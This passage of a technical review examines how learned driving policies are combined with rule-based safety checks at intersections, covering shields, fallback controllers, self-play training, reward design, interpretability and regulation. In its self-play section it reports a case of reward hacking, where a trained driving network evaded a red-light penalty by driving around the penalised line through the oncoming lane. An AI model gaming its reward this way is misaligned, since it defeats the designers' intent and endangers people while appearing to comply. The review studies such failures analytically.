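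SafetyNet had a related failure in simulation. The network's plan passed every check and moved the car close to the dividing line. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback took over but could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it.

One remedy is to choose a backup plan before letting the network act. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) first computes a backup trajectory with a safety guarantee, then constructs the other trajectories the robot might take. At an intersection, the backup would have to change from "stop before the conflict point" to "keep going until clear" when the car commits to crossing. The guarantee would still depend on assumptions about the other drivers.

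No one appears to have compared a switch with a weighted average at an intersection using the same network and rule. Judging by the arithmetic, the switch is better in an emergency and the average is better for small disagreements, where halving the difference does little harm and handing over the whole command would be excessive.

### Two driving systems in a Mercedes-Benz

Some cars on the road in 2025 and 2026 pair a learned driver with a second system. NVIDIA, which supplies driving software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, describes a neural system that does the core driving and a "classical" safety system that runs in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails. TechInformed quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying at the CES trade show in January 2026 that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" decides that "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system".

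This is almost exactly the Simplex idea, with uncertainty as the trigger. The evaluator is the hard part, because a neural network can be confident and wrong. Huang's description does not cover how the evaluator measures confidence, how it prevents repeated switching, or what the simpler system does if the car is already in the middle of a junction.

In June 2026, NVIDIA described Halos OS, a wider safety platform for driverless taxis in which deterministic, rule-based functions, such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, surround the AI models. Soares reports in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that a new S-Class intended for future robotaxi service also runs neural and classical systems in parallel.

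These documents are good evidence that a major supplier considers a second layer worthwhile, but they include no handover counts and no crash rates with and without the layer. The CLA's five-star Euro NCAP rating doesn't show the layer's effect either, because it partly reflects active safety features such as collision avoidance, which a car can have without a learned driver. The CLA's system is also level 2 driver assistance, which a human must supervise constantly, so even a good crash record would partly reflect the human driver acting as a second fallback.

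### Waymo's validation layer and its crash record

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver, so their record is more informative. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that a separate onboard layer verifies the learned driver's trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if one breaks a limit or risks a collision.

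The layer itself uses AI, including reinforcement learning, which departs from the Simplex principle that the second component should be simple enough to verify. Neither document specifies what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory. The layer is a shield if the car follows a corrected version of that trajectory, and a fallback if it switches to a separate emergency plan.

Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has tried such systems, so its view is informed, but it also competes with companies that are betting on them.

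Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo reports 96% fewer intersection crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, regardless of fault. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction of the eleven crash types in that comparison. A later edition of Waymo's safety data apparently covers the 127 million miles to September 2025 described in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). It lists 8 intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with the 118 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 87% and 97%.

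By March 2026 the total had reached 220 million miles, with 94% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries, according to Waymo. These numbers leave little doubt that a learned driver with a second layer can cross intersections more safely than people do in the areas Waymo serves. They don't measure the layer's contribution, because the same cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps and remote assistance. Separating the effects would require knowing how often the layer rejects trajectories and simulating what the car would otherwise have done each time. Waymo's numbers don't include a figure like SafetyNet's 7.9%.

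### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights at intersections across San Francisco. The outage affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that videos showed several of the company's cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

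The cars' rule was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they could also ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which remote help depends on. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

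The fallback here was a remote person, and uncertainty triggered it. Nothing published about the event indicates that the onboard validation layer failed or even intervened, so the event is not evidence against that layer. It does show that many cars may need the same fallback at the same time, a problem that tests with one car cannot reveal. If remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and fifteen arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, some of them blocking others.

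Stopping was also a poor substitute for a decision. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, so this fallback would score well on a count of collisions, but a car that stops at a junction holds up everyone behind it, including ambulances and fire engines.

Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the update is meant to help the cars handle outages better. If it does so by making the cars request human checks less often, it will shorten the queue of requests but also remove those checks from some crossings where the software has low confidence.

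## End-to-end learning: driving without a rule

Averages, shields and fallback controllers are all used because a network driving alone sometimes gives dangerous commands. This weakness was obvious in 2021, when the four networks in Wu and colleagues' table had collision ratios of 36% to 44% without the rule. If networks have become much safer since then, these methods are less useful, and a permanent average may even do harm, because it changes every command on which the network and the rule disagree.

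### Three ways to cross in 2021

*Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) compared a rule-based planner, plain reinforcement learning and a hybrid of learning and optimization at one simulated intersection. The intersection had traffic lights, three entry lanes on each road and 800 vehicles per lane per hour. The car had to turn left, go straight or turn right.

The rule-based planner searched for a collision-free trajectory, which a conventional controller then followed. Plain reinforcement learning trained a network with a reward of 100 for crossing safely and −100 for a collision. The hybrid generated three candidate paths from the road layout alone. One network estimated the penalty for following each path, and another computed the steering and acceleration for the path with the lowest penalty. These networks learned to stay close to a path over the next 2.5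 s, with a growing penalty for coming too near other vehicles or the road edge.

The table gives the results of 100 runs. The comfort index is 1.4 times the root mean square of acceleration, so a lower value means a gentler ride. It doesn't include jerk and can't be compared with the discomfort figures of Wu and colleagues.

| | Rule-based | Plain reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
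| Collisions | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Red lights run | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Average time to pass (s) | 24.4 | 6.73 | 7.86 |
| Comfort index | 1.41 | 3.21 | 1.84 |
| Decisions slower than 1 s | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The rule-based planner was safe and gentle, but it often stopped to wait and took more than three times as long as the hybrid. Plain end-to-end learning was the fastest, but it was also the roughest and by far the most dangerous.

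The reward for plain learning, as Guan and colleagues describe it, has no term for red lights, so the 17 violations are not surprising. The hybrid also had a shield, which replaced any unsafe command with the nearest one that avoided collisions for the next half second. Guan and colleagues added it because training makes the network only approximately safe. They didn't run the hybrid without the shield, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the avoided collisions are due to better training.

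### Learning from self-play

The biggest change since 2021 is how much practice the networks get. In self-play, copies of one network drive all the cars in a simulation, so the traffic improves as the network does. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a network at Apple on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in less than ten days, using one computer with eight graphics processors.

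Their simulator, Gigaflow, rewards each car for reaching its goal and penalises collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and excessive acceleration or jerk. The weights of these terms vary randomly from car to car, and no car can observe another's weights. The network therefore has to handle some cars that are cautious, others that tend to run red lights, and a few that drive against the traffic. Training also ignores up to 80% of the steps, mostly ordinary driving with little to learn from, which helps with the shortage of close encounters that Wu and colleagues had in light traffic.

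Without further training, the network beat the best earlier results, some of them from hand-designed planners, on three public benchmarks. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios in nuPlan, which is based on recorded city driving, and 187 in 44,097 (0.4%) in Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo's recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and considered the network at fault in none of those in nuPlan and five of those in Waymax. Many of the others began with vehicles already overlapping or involved simulated traffic that swerved into the car.

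In Gigaflow, the simulator that trained it, the network drove among copies of itself and averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. This is weak evidence of how safely it would drive on real roads. In 44,097 Waymax scenarios, it had five at-fault collisions. Each scenario covers less than 100 m, so the total distance is at most 4,410 km, and the collision rate is at least one every 882 km. The recorded scenes probably have more difficult moments per kilometre than ordinary driving, and erratic traffic or perception errors contributed to some of the five collisions, but the two figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

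Even so, averaging would not be worthwhile for a network this good. Suppose that a rule and the network differed on who should go first in one Waymax scenario in a thousand. Averaging them at ε = 0.5 could then create danger in about 44 scenarios to prevent five collisions.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from the company Applied Intuition, reports the first fully learned policy to lead both nuPlan's standard test and InterPlan, which tests rare situations such as construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. The policy learned without human demonstrations and drives without a fallback planner.

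Such results depend heavily on how varied the training is. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports an at-fault collision rate of 42.8% after training on 10 maps, 5.8% after 1,000 and 3.2% after 10,000. With 50,000 maps the rate was 3.8%, so it had stopped falling. For a network trained on 100 maps, adding half an hour of human driving data reduced the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, but adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Self-play may not be essential, since *DriveZero* (2026) found that it had no consistent advantage over training a single car among recorded and rule-driven traffic.

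#### When the reward leaves something out

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a system like Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the one that was better at completing routes had 57 years of simulated experience, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. It scored 29 out of 100 on the main CARLA benchmark, where Gigaflow's network scored 93.

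Ignoring traffic rules contributed far more to the network's low score than collisions did. Across three benchmarks, the network hit other vehicles 15 times and a pedestrian once, which Sisask and colleagues consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record. Two of these collisions happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop.

Their network learned to give way fairly well but not to stop at stop signs. The reward had no penalty for passing a stop sign without stopping, because most stop lines in Tartu are at yield signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24% it yielded but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

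The simulator represented a red light as a line across the entry lane and penalised the car for crossing it. In about 16% of the 110 inspected red-light violations, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. This is reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend. Most of the other violations arose because the two simulators differ in what counts as running a red light.

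A policy that drives well among copies of itself also won't necessarily drive well among people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. Sisask and colleagues saw a similar failure with the benchmark's simulated drivers. Their car sometimes pulled out to pass another vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the road.

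#### From exact positions to camera images

The networks in Gigaflow, TerraZero and the Tartu project, like Wu and colleagues' network, receive lists of positions and speeds. Self-play has recently also produced policies that drive from images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a camera-based policy trained by self-play had an average collision speed of 1.95 m/s. The version trained by imitation averaged 5.27 m/s, which means about seven times the kinetic energy. The imitation version did better in the hardest group of tests, which the paper attributes to a less safe driving style.

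*Argus* (2026) reports 105.9 km per infraction for its self-play policy, compared with 11.6 km for an earlier one. The newer policy also reached 23% fewer goals, so some of the improvement came from caution. In tests on recorded traffic, other cars hit it from behind in 147 scenes, because recorded cars do not react when it drives more slowly than the original car did. A collision count can therefore depend on the test's traffic as much as on the driver. Further training on recorded scenes reduced the number of scenes with these collisions to 13.

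### Learned drivers at intersections without signals

The general benchmarks include intersections but do not report results for them separately. The closest recent match to Wu and colleagues' problem is in *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (Dong and Guo, 2025). Dong and Guo's network chooses an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² for cars within 30 m of a four-way crossing. Cars may go straight or turn left, and the traffic volumes come from Colorado Springs.

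Dong and Guo trained the network by reinforcement learning with an additional signal for risk. A second network reads the last ten situations and commands and estimates how likely they are to end in a collision. The reward then includes this estimate at every step, so the driving network does not have to wait for a crash to learn that a command was dangerous. (As printed, the formula adds the risk to the reward instead of subtracting it, which would encourage dangerous driving. A minus sign is probably missing.)

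They compared their network with two other methods over 1,500 test rounds. One lets cars cross in order of arrival. The other is a learned policy that chooses only "go" or "stop". When several conflicting cars choose to go, a rule admits the one with the highest priority.

| Method | Collisions per vehicle crossing | Average wait (s) |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0% | 199.26 |
| Learned go or stop, with priority rule | 0.19% | 61.57 |
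| Learned acceleration | 0.1% | 50.81 |

As in 2021, the rule avoided all collisions and made cars wait much longer. But first come, first served is a crude rule. The rule in Jiang and colleagues' 2020 simulations reduced speed by at most about 3%, although those simulations had no turning traffic.

A collision rate of 0.1% is a large improvement on 31 crashes in 100 runs, but it is far too high for a real road. A car that crossed ten such intersections a day would have a collision about every hundred days. The risk signal also seems to have contributed little to safety. In a separate test, the collision rate was 0.068% without it and 0.061% with it.

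Fan's simulations of mixed traffic compare learned control with traffic lights. When four of the 14 intersections were under learned control and the rest had fixed-time signals, the collision rate was 1.06% with 80% robot vehicles and 3.14% with 20%. Both rates are roughly twice those with twelve intersections under learned control. A baseline that Fan does not define had rates of 2.82% and 6.89%. These figures are useful for comparing the arrangements but not for estimating real risk, because no real city has 7% of its vehicles collide within 15 minutes of driving.

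### Rules inside learned systems

In both of these studies, a hand-written formula drives the car until it is 30 m from the intersection. This is the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule for following another car:

a = a_max · (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²)

s* = s₀ + T·v + v·Δv / (2·√(a_max·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. a_max is the maximum acceleration, b a comfortable deceleration, s₀ the gap when standing still and T the desired time gap. In Dong and Guo's settings, a_max is 3 m/s², s₀ is 10 m and T is 1.5 s. If a car with a desired speed of 10 m/s is 20 m behind another and both are moving at 8 m/s, s* is 22 m and the car brakes at about 1.9 m/s².

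The network takes over early enough to decide whether the car yields or goes, since a car 30 m away at 10 m/s can still do either. No rule changes the network's acceleration after that. The policy that chooses "go" or "stop" is less independent, because its priority rule can keep the car from entering even when the policy has chosen "go".

Other systems use hand-written parts to carry out the network's decisions. Li and colleagues describe networks that choose a behaviour, such as yielding or changing lane, and leave its execution to a tracking controller. The controller follows a path or speed without responding to other vehicles, so it is not a safety rule like Wu and colleagues'. It can smooth the network's choices but won't correct a decision to pull out in front of another vehicle.

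On public roads, companies usually keep a check that does respond to other vehicles. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, trains its SuperDrive system partly by self-play. The learned planner proposes several trajectories, and a layer called Guardrails screens them for collisions and other basic constraints before the truck follows one. Waymo's cars and the Mercedes-Benz CLA also have a second layer. Because all these systems have a check, they don't show that a network can drive safely on real roads without one, however well networks do in simulation.

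### Putting the rules into training

Rules can also be used during training, as part of the reward, as a source of examples, or to grade the network's commands. Gigaflow and TerraZero include rules in the reward by penalising traffic violations. A network trained with rules doesn't have to be averaged with them on the road, but it obeys them only as well as it has learned to.

#### A reward for keeping a safe distance

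A reward that penalises only the crash itself can have perverse results. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, give the example of a car whose path is blocked. If the reward also penalises lack of progress, the penalty for a long wait can exceed the penalty for a collision, and the policy with the highest reward is then to hit the obstacle.

They therefore penalise dangerous situations before any contact. One penalty grows as another vehicle comes within a fixed distance. Another uses the distances of responsibility-sensitive safety, the rules that some shields check. For vehicles on crossing paths, it instead uses a time to collision, computed as if both vehicles were accelerating as hard as they could:

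penalty = −log₁₀(time to collision / 7 s)

The penalty is 0 at 7 s or more, 0.3 at 3.5 s and 1 at 0.7 s or less. If several vehicles are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts.

They tested the reward in CARLA at intersections without signals that the network had not seen in training. The share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 35.5% to 19.6% in lighter traffic and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the densest traffic. However, the network left the road in 7.3% of runs in lighter traffic and 12.8% in the densest, up from almost none. Leaving the road thus offset about half of the reduction in collisions in the densest traffic, and the share of successful runs there rose only from 36.3% to 48.4%.

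This network worked from camera and lidar data, which partly explains why it crashed much more often than networks that receive exact positions. It output a speed and a position in the lane, and a hand-written planner and controller handled the rest of the driving. The reward clearly helped, but the network still crashed in more than a third of runs in dense traffic, so its output needs a check.

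#### Guidance from an imperfect controller

A hand-written controller can also help a network learn a behavior it is unlikely to discover by itself. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies a car stuck behind two slow vehicles on a simulated highway. To escape, the car has to slow down, move into the gap behind the vehicle in the next lane and then overtake. Slowing down lowers the reward at first, so a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to keep following the slow traffic.

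Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple controller that can perform the manoeuvre but drives slowly. They penalised the network for choosing differently from the controller, and reduced the weight of this penalty during training. They also mixed 200 recorded episodes of the controller's driving into the training data, with a bonus for the recorded actions. These recordings made up 60% of the data at first and none after a thousand episodes.

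The trained network escaped in every test and never collided. It averaged 12.55 m/s, compared with the controller's 11.51 m/s, and collected nearly twice the reward. Both kinds of guidance were necessary. With the penalty alone, the network never escaped, and with the recordings alone, it always escaped but crashed in 5% of tests.

Cheng and colleagues, who averaged the network's and the rule's commands during training, kept the rule's share constant in most of their experiments. Here the controller's influence fades, so its slowness doesn't hold the network back, but the car also loses the protection of its caution. The tests used the same simple situation as the training, with no traffic behind the car, so they don't show how the network would drive in an unfamiliar one. At an intersection, a controller could similarly demonstrate slowing down early to let another car pass.

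#### The Highway Code as a grader

A vision-language-action model turns images and text into driving commands, often with a written explanation. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained in two stages. The model first learned to imitate an automated driver in the CARLA simulator. Then a program graded its commands against the UK Highway Code's rules on safe speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

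For each image, the model proposes four commands. A simple vehicle model predicts the effect of each command, and a separate vision-language model lists relevant facts about the scene, such as a wet road or a waiting pedestrian. The program scores each applicable rule +1 if the command satisfies it and −1 if it does not. The reward is the average score, plus a small bonus for satisfied rules, minus the squared difference from the automated driver's command. Training then makes commands with higher rewards more likely.

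When two rules apply, the rule part of the reward is 1.05 if a command satisfies both and 0.025 if it breaks one of them. This part of the reward therefore favors departing from the demonstrator when the demonstrator breaks a rule.

The second stage raised the share of rule checks passed on about 3,600 test images from 92.9% to 97.6%. The model improved most at giving way, where it failed every check after imitation and passed every one after the second stage. On icy roads, the share of cases in which it kept to a safe speed rose from 43.6% to 100%. Following distance barely improved. Its average score rose from 0.75 to about 0.8, which means the model still broke the rule in roughly one case in ten.

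These are grades for commands on still images, not results from driving. The model passes the test for giving way if it begins to slow down, even if it would not slow down enough. The same kind of program grades both the training and the test, so if the vision model overlooks a pedestrian, the same mistake can go unpenalized in both. Dagda and colleagues do not include priority between cars on crossing roads, which is the central problem at the intersection.

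### What driving without a rule gains and loses

When a network drives alone, nobody has to choose a weight ε. The car applies the network's braking command in full, and there is no risk of a collision caused by averaging a plan to pass first with a plan to pass second. Training can also use information that the car lacks on the road. Abouelazm and colleagues could compute the reward from exact distances in the simulator, although the network had only camera and lidar data. A rule running on the car would have to estimate those distances.

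The drawback is that nothing corrects the network when it makes a mistake. A penalty in training makes dangerous commands rarer but doesn't block those the network still issues. If the vision-language-action model follows another car too closely in one case in ten, a shield with the same distance formula and information could catch each case and require more braking. A rule is also harder to change once a network has learned it. If Sisask and colleagues wanted their car to stop at every stop sign, they would have to change the reward and train again, whereas an engineer could add the requirement directly to a rule-based check.

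However, checking the output does not fix a badly written rule. The Tartu network avoided the red-light penalty by driving around the line, and a shield that tested only whether the car crossed that line would not have stopped it.

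## Does adding a rule make the driving interpretable?

Wu and colleagues give the network's "poor interpretability" as one reason for averaging its command with the rule's, but they don't define or measure interpretability.

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, quotes two definitions from technical standards in its report *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). A system is interpretable if people can assign meanings to its elements, and explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a way that people understand. Neither definition covers everything people want from a readable driving system. A passenger may ask how the car computed a command, a crash investigator may ask which component caused it, and an engineer may ask whether anything about it can be proved.

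Suppose a car's log records a braking event in which the rule commands −3 m/s², the network commands +1 m/s² and the network weight ε is 0.5. The car brakes at 1 m/s².

### Reading how the car computed the command

The last step is easy to read, since 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−3) = −1. A reader can also trace the rule's command further back. In the earlier example, with a vehicle 5 m ahead and a time to collision of 0.5 s, the rule brakes fully because the time to collision is so short. If it had been longer than a second, the rule would have braked at only 1.6 m/s².

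The network's command is much harder to trace. The network's final unit multiplies the tanh of a sum by 3, so a command of +1 means the sum was about 0.35. That sum depends on the 18 inputs through two layers of 64 units each. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but the values those units compute have no assigned meaning.

Knowing which inputs mattered most would help only a little. The International Transport Forum reproduces an example in which almost the same part of an image correlated highly with two entirely different conclusions. Similarly, learning that the nearest car's position mattered would not show whether the network was going to yield to that car or pass ahead of it.

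The weight is visible too, but Wu and colleagues don't explain why they set it to 0.5. If the weight varied with the safety margin, the log could at least record the reason for its value.

The car also executes a command that neither component proposed. An imminent collision is a reason to brake fully, and a plan to pass first would be a reason to accelerate, but neither is a reason to brake gently. The only explanation for braking at 1 m/s² is that the two proposed commands average to that value.

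A readable reason can still be a poor one. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that covers the UN's work on vehicle rules, tested simple danger measures on driving data with 1,402 crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so time to collision would misrank about one such pair in six.

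Mistakes are easier to find in a readable rule. The printed rule appears to have the wrong sign, which a reader can notice because the formula is only two lines long. Someone would probably notice a similar mistake in the network's roughly 5,400 parameters only from how the car drives.

### Finding the component responsible

For a single command, the log makes it easy to calculate what the car would have done without the network. It would have braked at 3 m/s², so the network reduced the braking by 2 m/s². If coasting is the baseline instead, the network added only 0.5 m/s² to the acceleration and the rule subtracted 1.5 m/s². Both calculations are correct, but the first is more useful here because the difference between the two commands is the network's imitation error.

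Running the rule alongside the network is useful because an engineer could search the logs for large differences between their commands and find the situations that the network learned badly. But the car only has to compute and record both commands for this, not execute their average.

A crash is harder to attribute because it results from a series of commands. In the earlier crossing example, the network commands +1 m/s² to pass first, the rule commands −1 m/s² to pass second, and their average, zero, causes a collision. Removing either component would have prevented the crash. An investigator who tested them separately would find that both had given safe commands and the fault lay in the decision to average them. The International Transport Forum warns that automated vehicles can behave dangerously while operating exactly as designed, and this would be an example.

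In other crashes, the investigator could replay the recorded traffic in a simulator and set ε to zero at successively earlier moments to find the last moment at which the rule alone could have avoided the collision. The result would depend partly on how the simulated drivers responded to the car's changed behaviour.

### Whether a verified rule verifies the car

A rule that engineers have proved safe makes a car safe if it can override the car's other controllers, as in the Simplex architecture, but including the rule is not enough by itself.

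The argument fails for an average because a proof about the rule applies only to a car that executes the rule's commands. In the logged event, the proof would cover braking at 3 m/s², but the car brakes at 1 m/s². From 12 m/s, the car would stop in 24 m at 3 m/s² and in 72 m at 1 m/s². The International Transport Forum similarly says that an automated vehicle cannot be certified by testing each element and adding up the results.

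Engineers can still prove a weaker guarantee by redoing the proof for a car with weaker brakes. The earlier bound shows that when the rule brakes fully, the car's braking is at least 3 − 6ε even with the worst possible network, so they can use that value as the weaker car's full braking.

| Network weight ε | Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 12 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 24 |
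| 0.1 | 2.4 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No guarantee |

At ε = 0.1, a rule that begins full braking at least 30 m before a line stops the car in time even with the worst possible network, but this requires the car to brake earlier. At a crossing, the engineer would also have to allow for a network that brakes when the rule would have the car pass first, since arriving late can be as dangerous as arriving early.

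Another approach is to limit how far the network's command can differ from the rule's. If an engineer could prove that the network's command never exceeds the rule's by more than 1 m/s², the average at ε = 0.5 would never exceed the rule's command by more than 0.5 m/s². Logs can't prove such a limit, though the logged event with a difference of 4 m/s² rules out any limit below 4 m/s².

### What an investigator could read from each log

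The table shows the same event under four designs. The shield checks for braking at 2 m/s² or harder and uses the rule as its fallback controller.

| Design | Executed (m/s²) | What a full log explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted output | −1 | How much each command contributed | Why the network chose +1, and why it had half the weight |
| Shield | −2 | Which condition the network's command failed, and by how much | Why the network chose +1 |
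| Fallback controller | −3 | When the monitor took control from the network, and which threshold triggered it | Why the network chose +1 |
| End-to-end learning | +1 | What the network received and commanded | Why the network chose +1 |

None of the designs shows why the network chose a particular command. The shield and the fallback controller do show why the car didn't follow that command, which is often what an investigator needs to know. If a car with a shield crashes, either the check accepted a dangerous command, no safe command was left, or the car failed to carry out the command. Each of these faults is in a different part of the system. With a weighted output, the network and the rule both affect the acceleration at every step, so the fault is harder to locate.

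A shield or fallback controller doesn't help explain the driving while the network's commands pass the check. In SafetyNet's San Francisco road tests, the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. For the other 92%, a reader could learn from the log only that the network's plan had passed.

The law requires a car to record much less than a full log. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles list events such as a detected collision, a system failure, and the start and end of an emergency operation. For each event, the car must store the date, time, position and software version, and the reason "as appropriate". The time must be accurate to within one second, and the simulated car would execute ten commands in that second.

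The list doesn't include separate commands from a network and a rule. Emergency braking by a fallback controller would probably appear as the start of an emergency operation. But if weighted averaging reduced the braking from 3 to 1 m/s², that would not be an event on the list, so the visible shares of the network and the rule in the output would help an investigator only if the manufacturer chose to record them.

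TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares the recorder for automated driving to an aircraft's black box. The recorder's time-stamped flags are meant to let investigators reconstruct what the system did and check whether it responded correctly, for example by falling back to a safe stop. These flags suit designs with clear switches better than one that continuously mixes two commands.

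### Policies that people can read

A designer can also replace the network with a policy that people can read directly. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, used reinforcement learning to train decision trees. Each branching point compares one input with a threshold, for instance by checking whether a certain car is moving faster than 5 m/s. Each path ends at a short formula that computes the command from a few inputs. To trace a command through a tree with 16 end points, a person has to follow four comparisons and one formula.

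Training a tree this way is difficult because the usual methods adjust parameters in small steps, and a small step rarely changes the answer to a yes-or-no test. Paleja and colleagues start each test with a weight for every input and keep only the input with the largest weight. In their example, the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 2 and 1, and the threshold is 1. The tree drops the second input and computes 2 · 2 − 1 = 3. A smooth function turns this into a probability of 0.95, and the tree takes the "yes" branch. Training adjusts the parameters as if the tree used the smooth function's output, but the tree acts on the yes-or-no answer even during training, so the same tree can be used for driving.

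One of their tests used a simulated figure-8 road, where vehicles cross paths in the middle. The policy set one vehicle's acceleration and scored higher for keeping traffic flowing steadily. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard errors.

| Policy | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree trained by reinforcement learning, two inputs per formula | 125 | 1,089 ± 22 |
| Tree trained to imitate the large network | 46 | 1,114 ± 10 |
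| Small network | 103 | 868 ± 101 |
| Medium network | 1,021 | 1,078 ± 31 |
| Large network | 73,473 | 1,104 ± 9 |

Both trees did about as well as the large network. The tree that imitated the network learned by Ross and colleagues' procedure, which records the demonstrator's commands in situations that the learner's own driving leads to. Another tree learned only from recordings of its demonstrator's driving, as Wu and colleagues' network did. It scored 831, even though it had 256 end points instead of 16.

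Simplifying a policy after training worked badly. A smooth version of the tree scored 1,033, but its readable conversion scored only 323. Paleja and colleagues also distrust explanations added to a finished network, which can be wrong or apply only in some situations. The same doubt applies to the written explanations that some vision-language-action models produce alongside their commands.

The paper's headline claim is that the trees outperform other methods by up to 33% in driving tasks. That figure seems to come from a multi-lane ring road, where the best tree scored 1,281 and the three networks scored 646, 1,012 and 1,240. The tree beats the networks' average by 33% but the best network by only about 3%, which is still impressive for a tree with 269 parameters.

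Trees also make some proofs simple. Suppose an end point applies when the nearest crossing car is at a distance d of up to 10 m, and its formula is a = 0.1 · d − 3. Because the formula is a straight line, an engineer only has to check d = 0 and d = 10, which give −3 and −2 m/s². The car therefore always brakes at 2 m/s² or harder in this situation. Proving that the car never collides would still require assumptions about the other cars.

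These results are encouraging for an intersection policy that receives exact positions and speeds. They support the view of participants at the International Transport Forum's roundtable that explainability and accuracy don't necessarily conflict. But the scores measure reward, not collisions or jerk. A tree's command can also jump at a threshold, as the rule's does, so replacing Wu and colleagues' network with a tree could lose the smoothness that was the best reason for having a network. Trees also seem poorly suited to camera images, since a test of one pixel's brightness would mean little to a reader.

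The International Transport Forum favours systems that are explainable by design, partly because they would help crash investigators. It recognises that such systems could expose developers' trade secrets, and suggests that an independent regulator or third party could manage the investigations.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators are moving towards asking manufacturers to justify the driving system as a whole, without prescribing how a network and a rule should work together. The most important new text, UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving, requires audited safety management systems and test environments that meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this in a safety case,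 a document of claims, arguments and evidence, and the regulation prescribes no fixed test procedures.

The regulation is not yet in force. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object, according to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30, 2026. In the United States, the road-safety regulator NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and accepting comments until July 2027.

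A verified shield would fit easily into a safety case. The manufacturer could claim that the car never executes a command that fails the check, and support this with a proof and tests of the check's assumptions. For a weighted output at ε = 0.5, the manufacturer would have to make the claim about the average and would need far more evidence from driving. Nothing in the published summaries rules out this approach.

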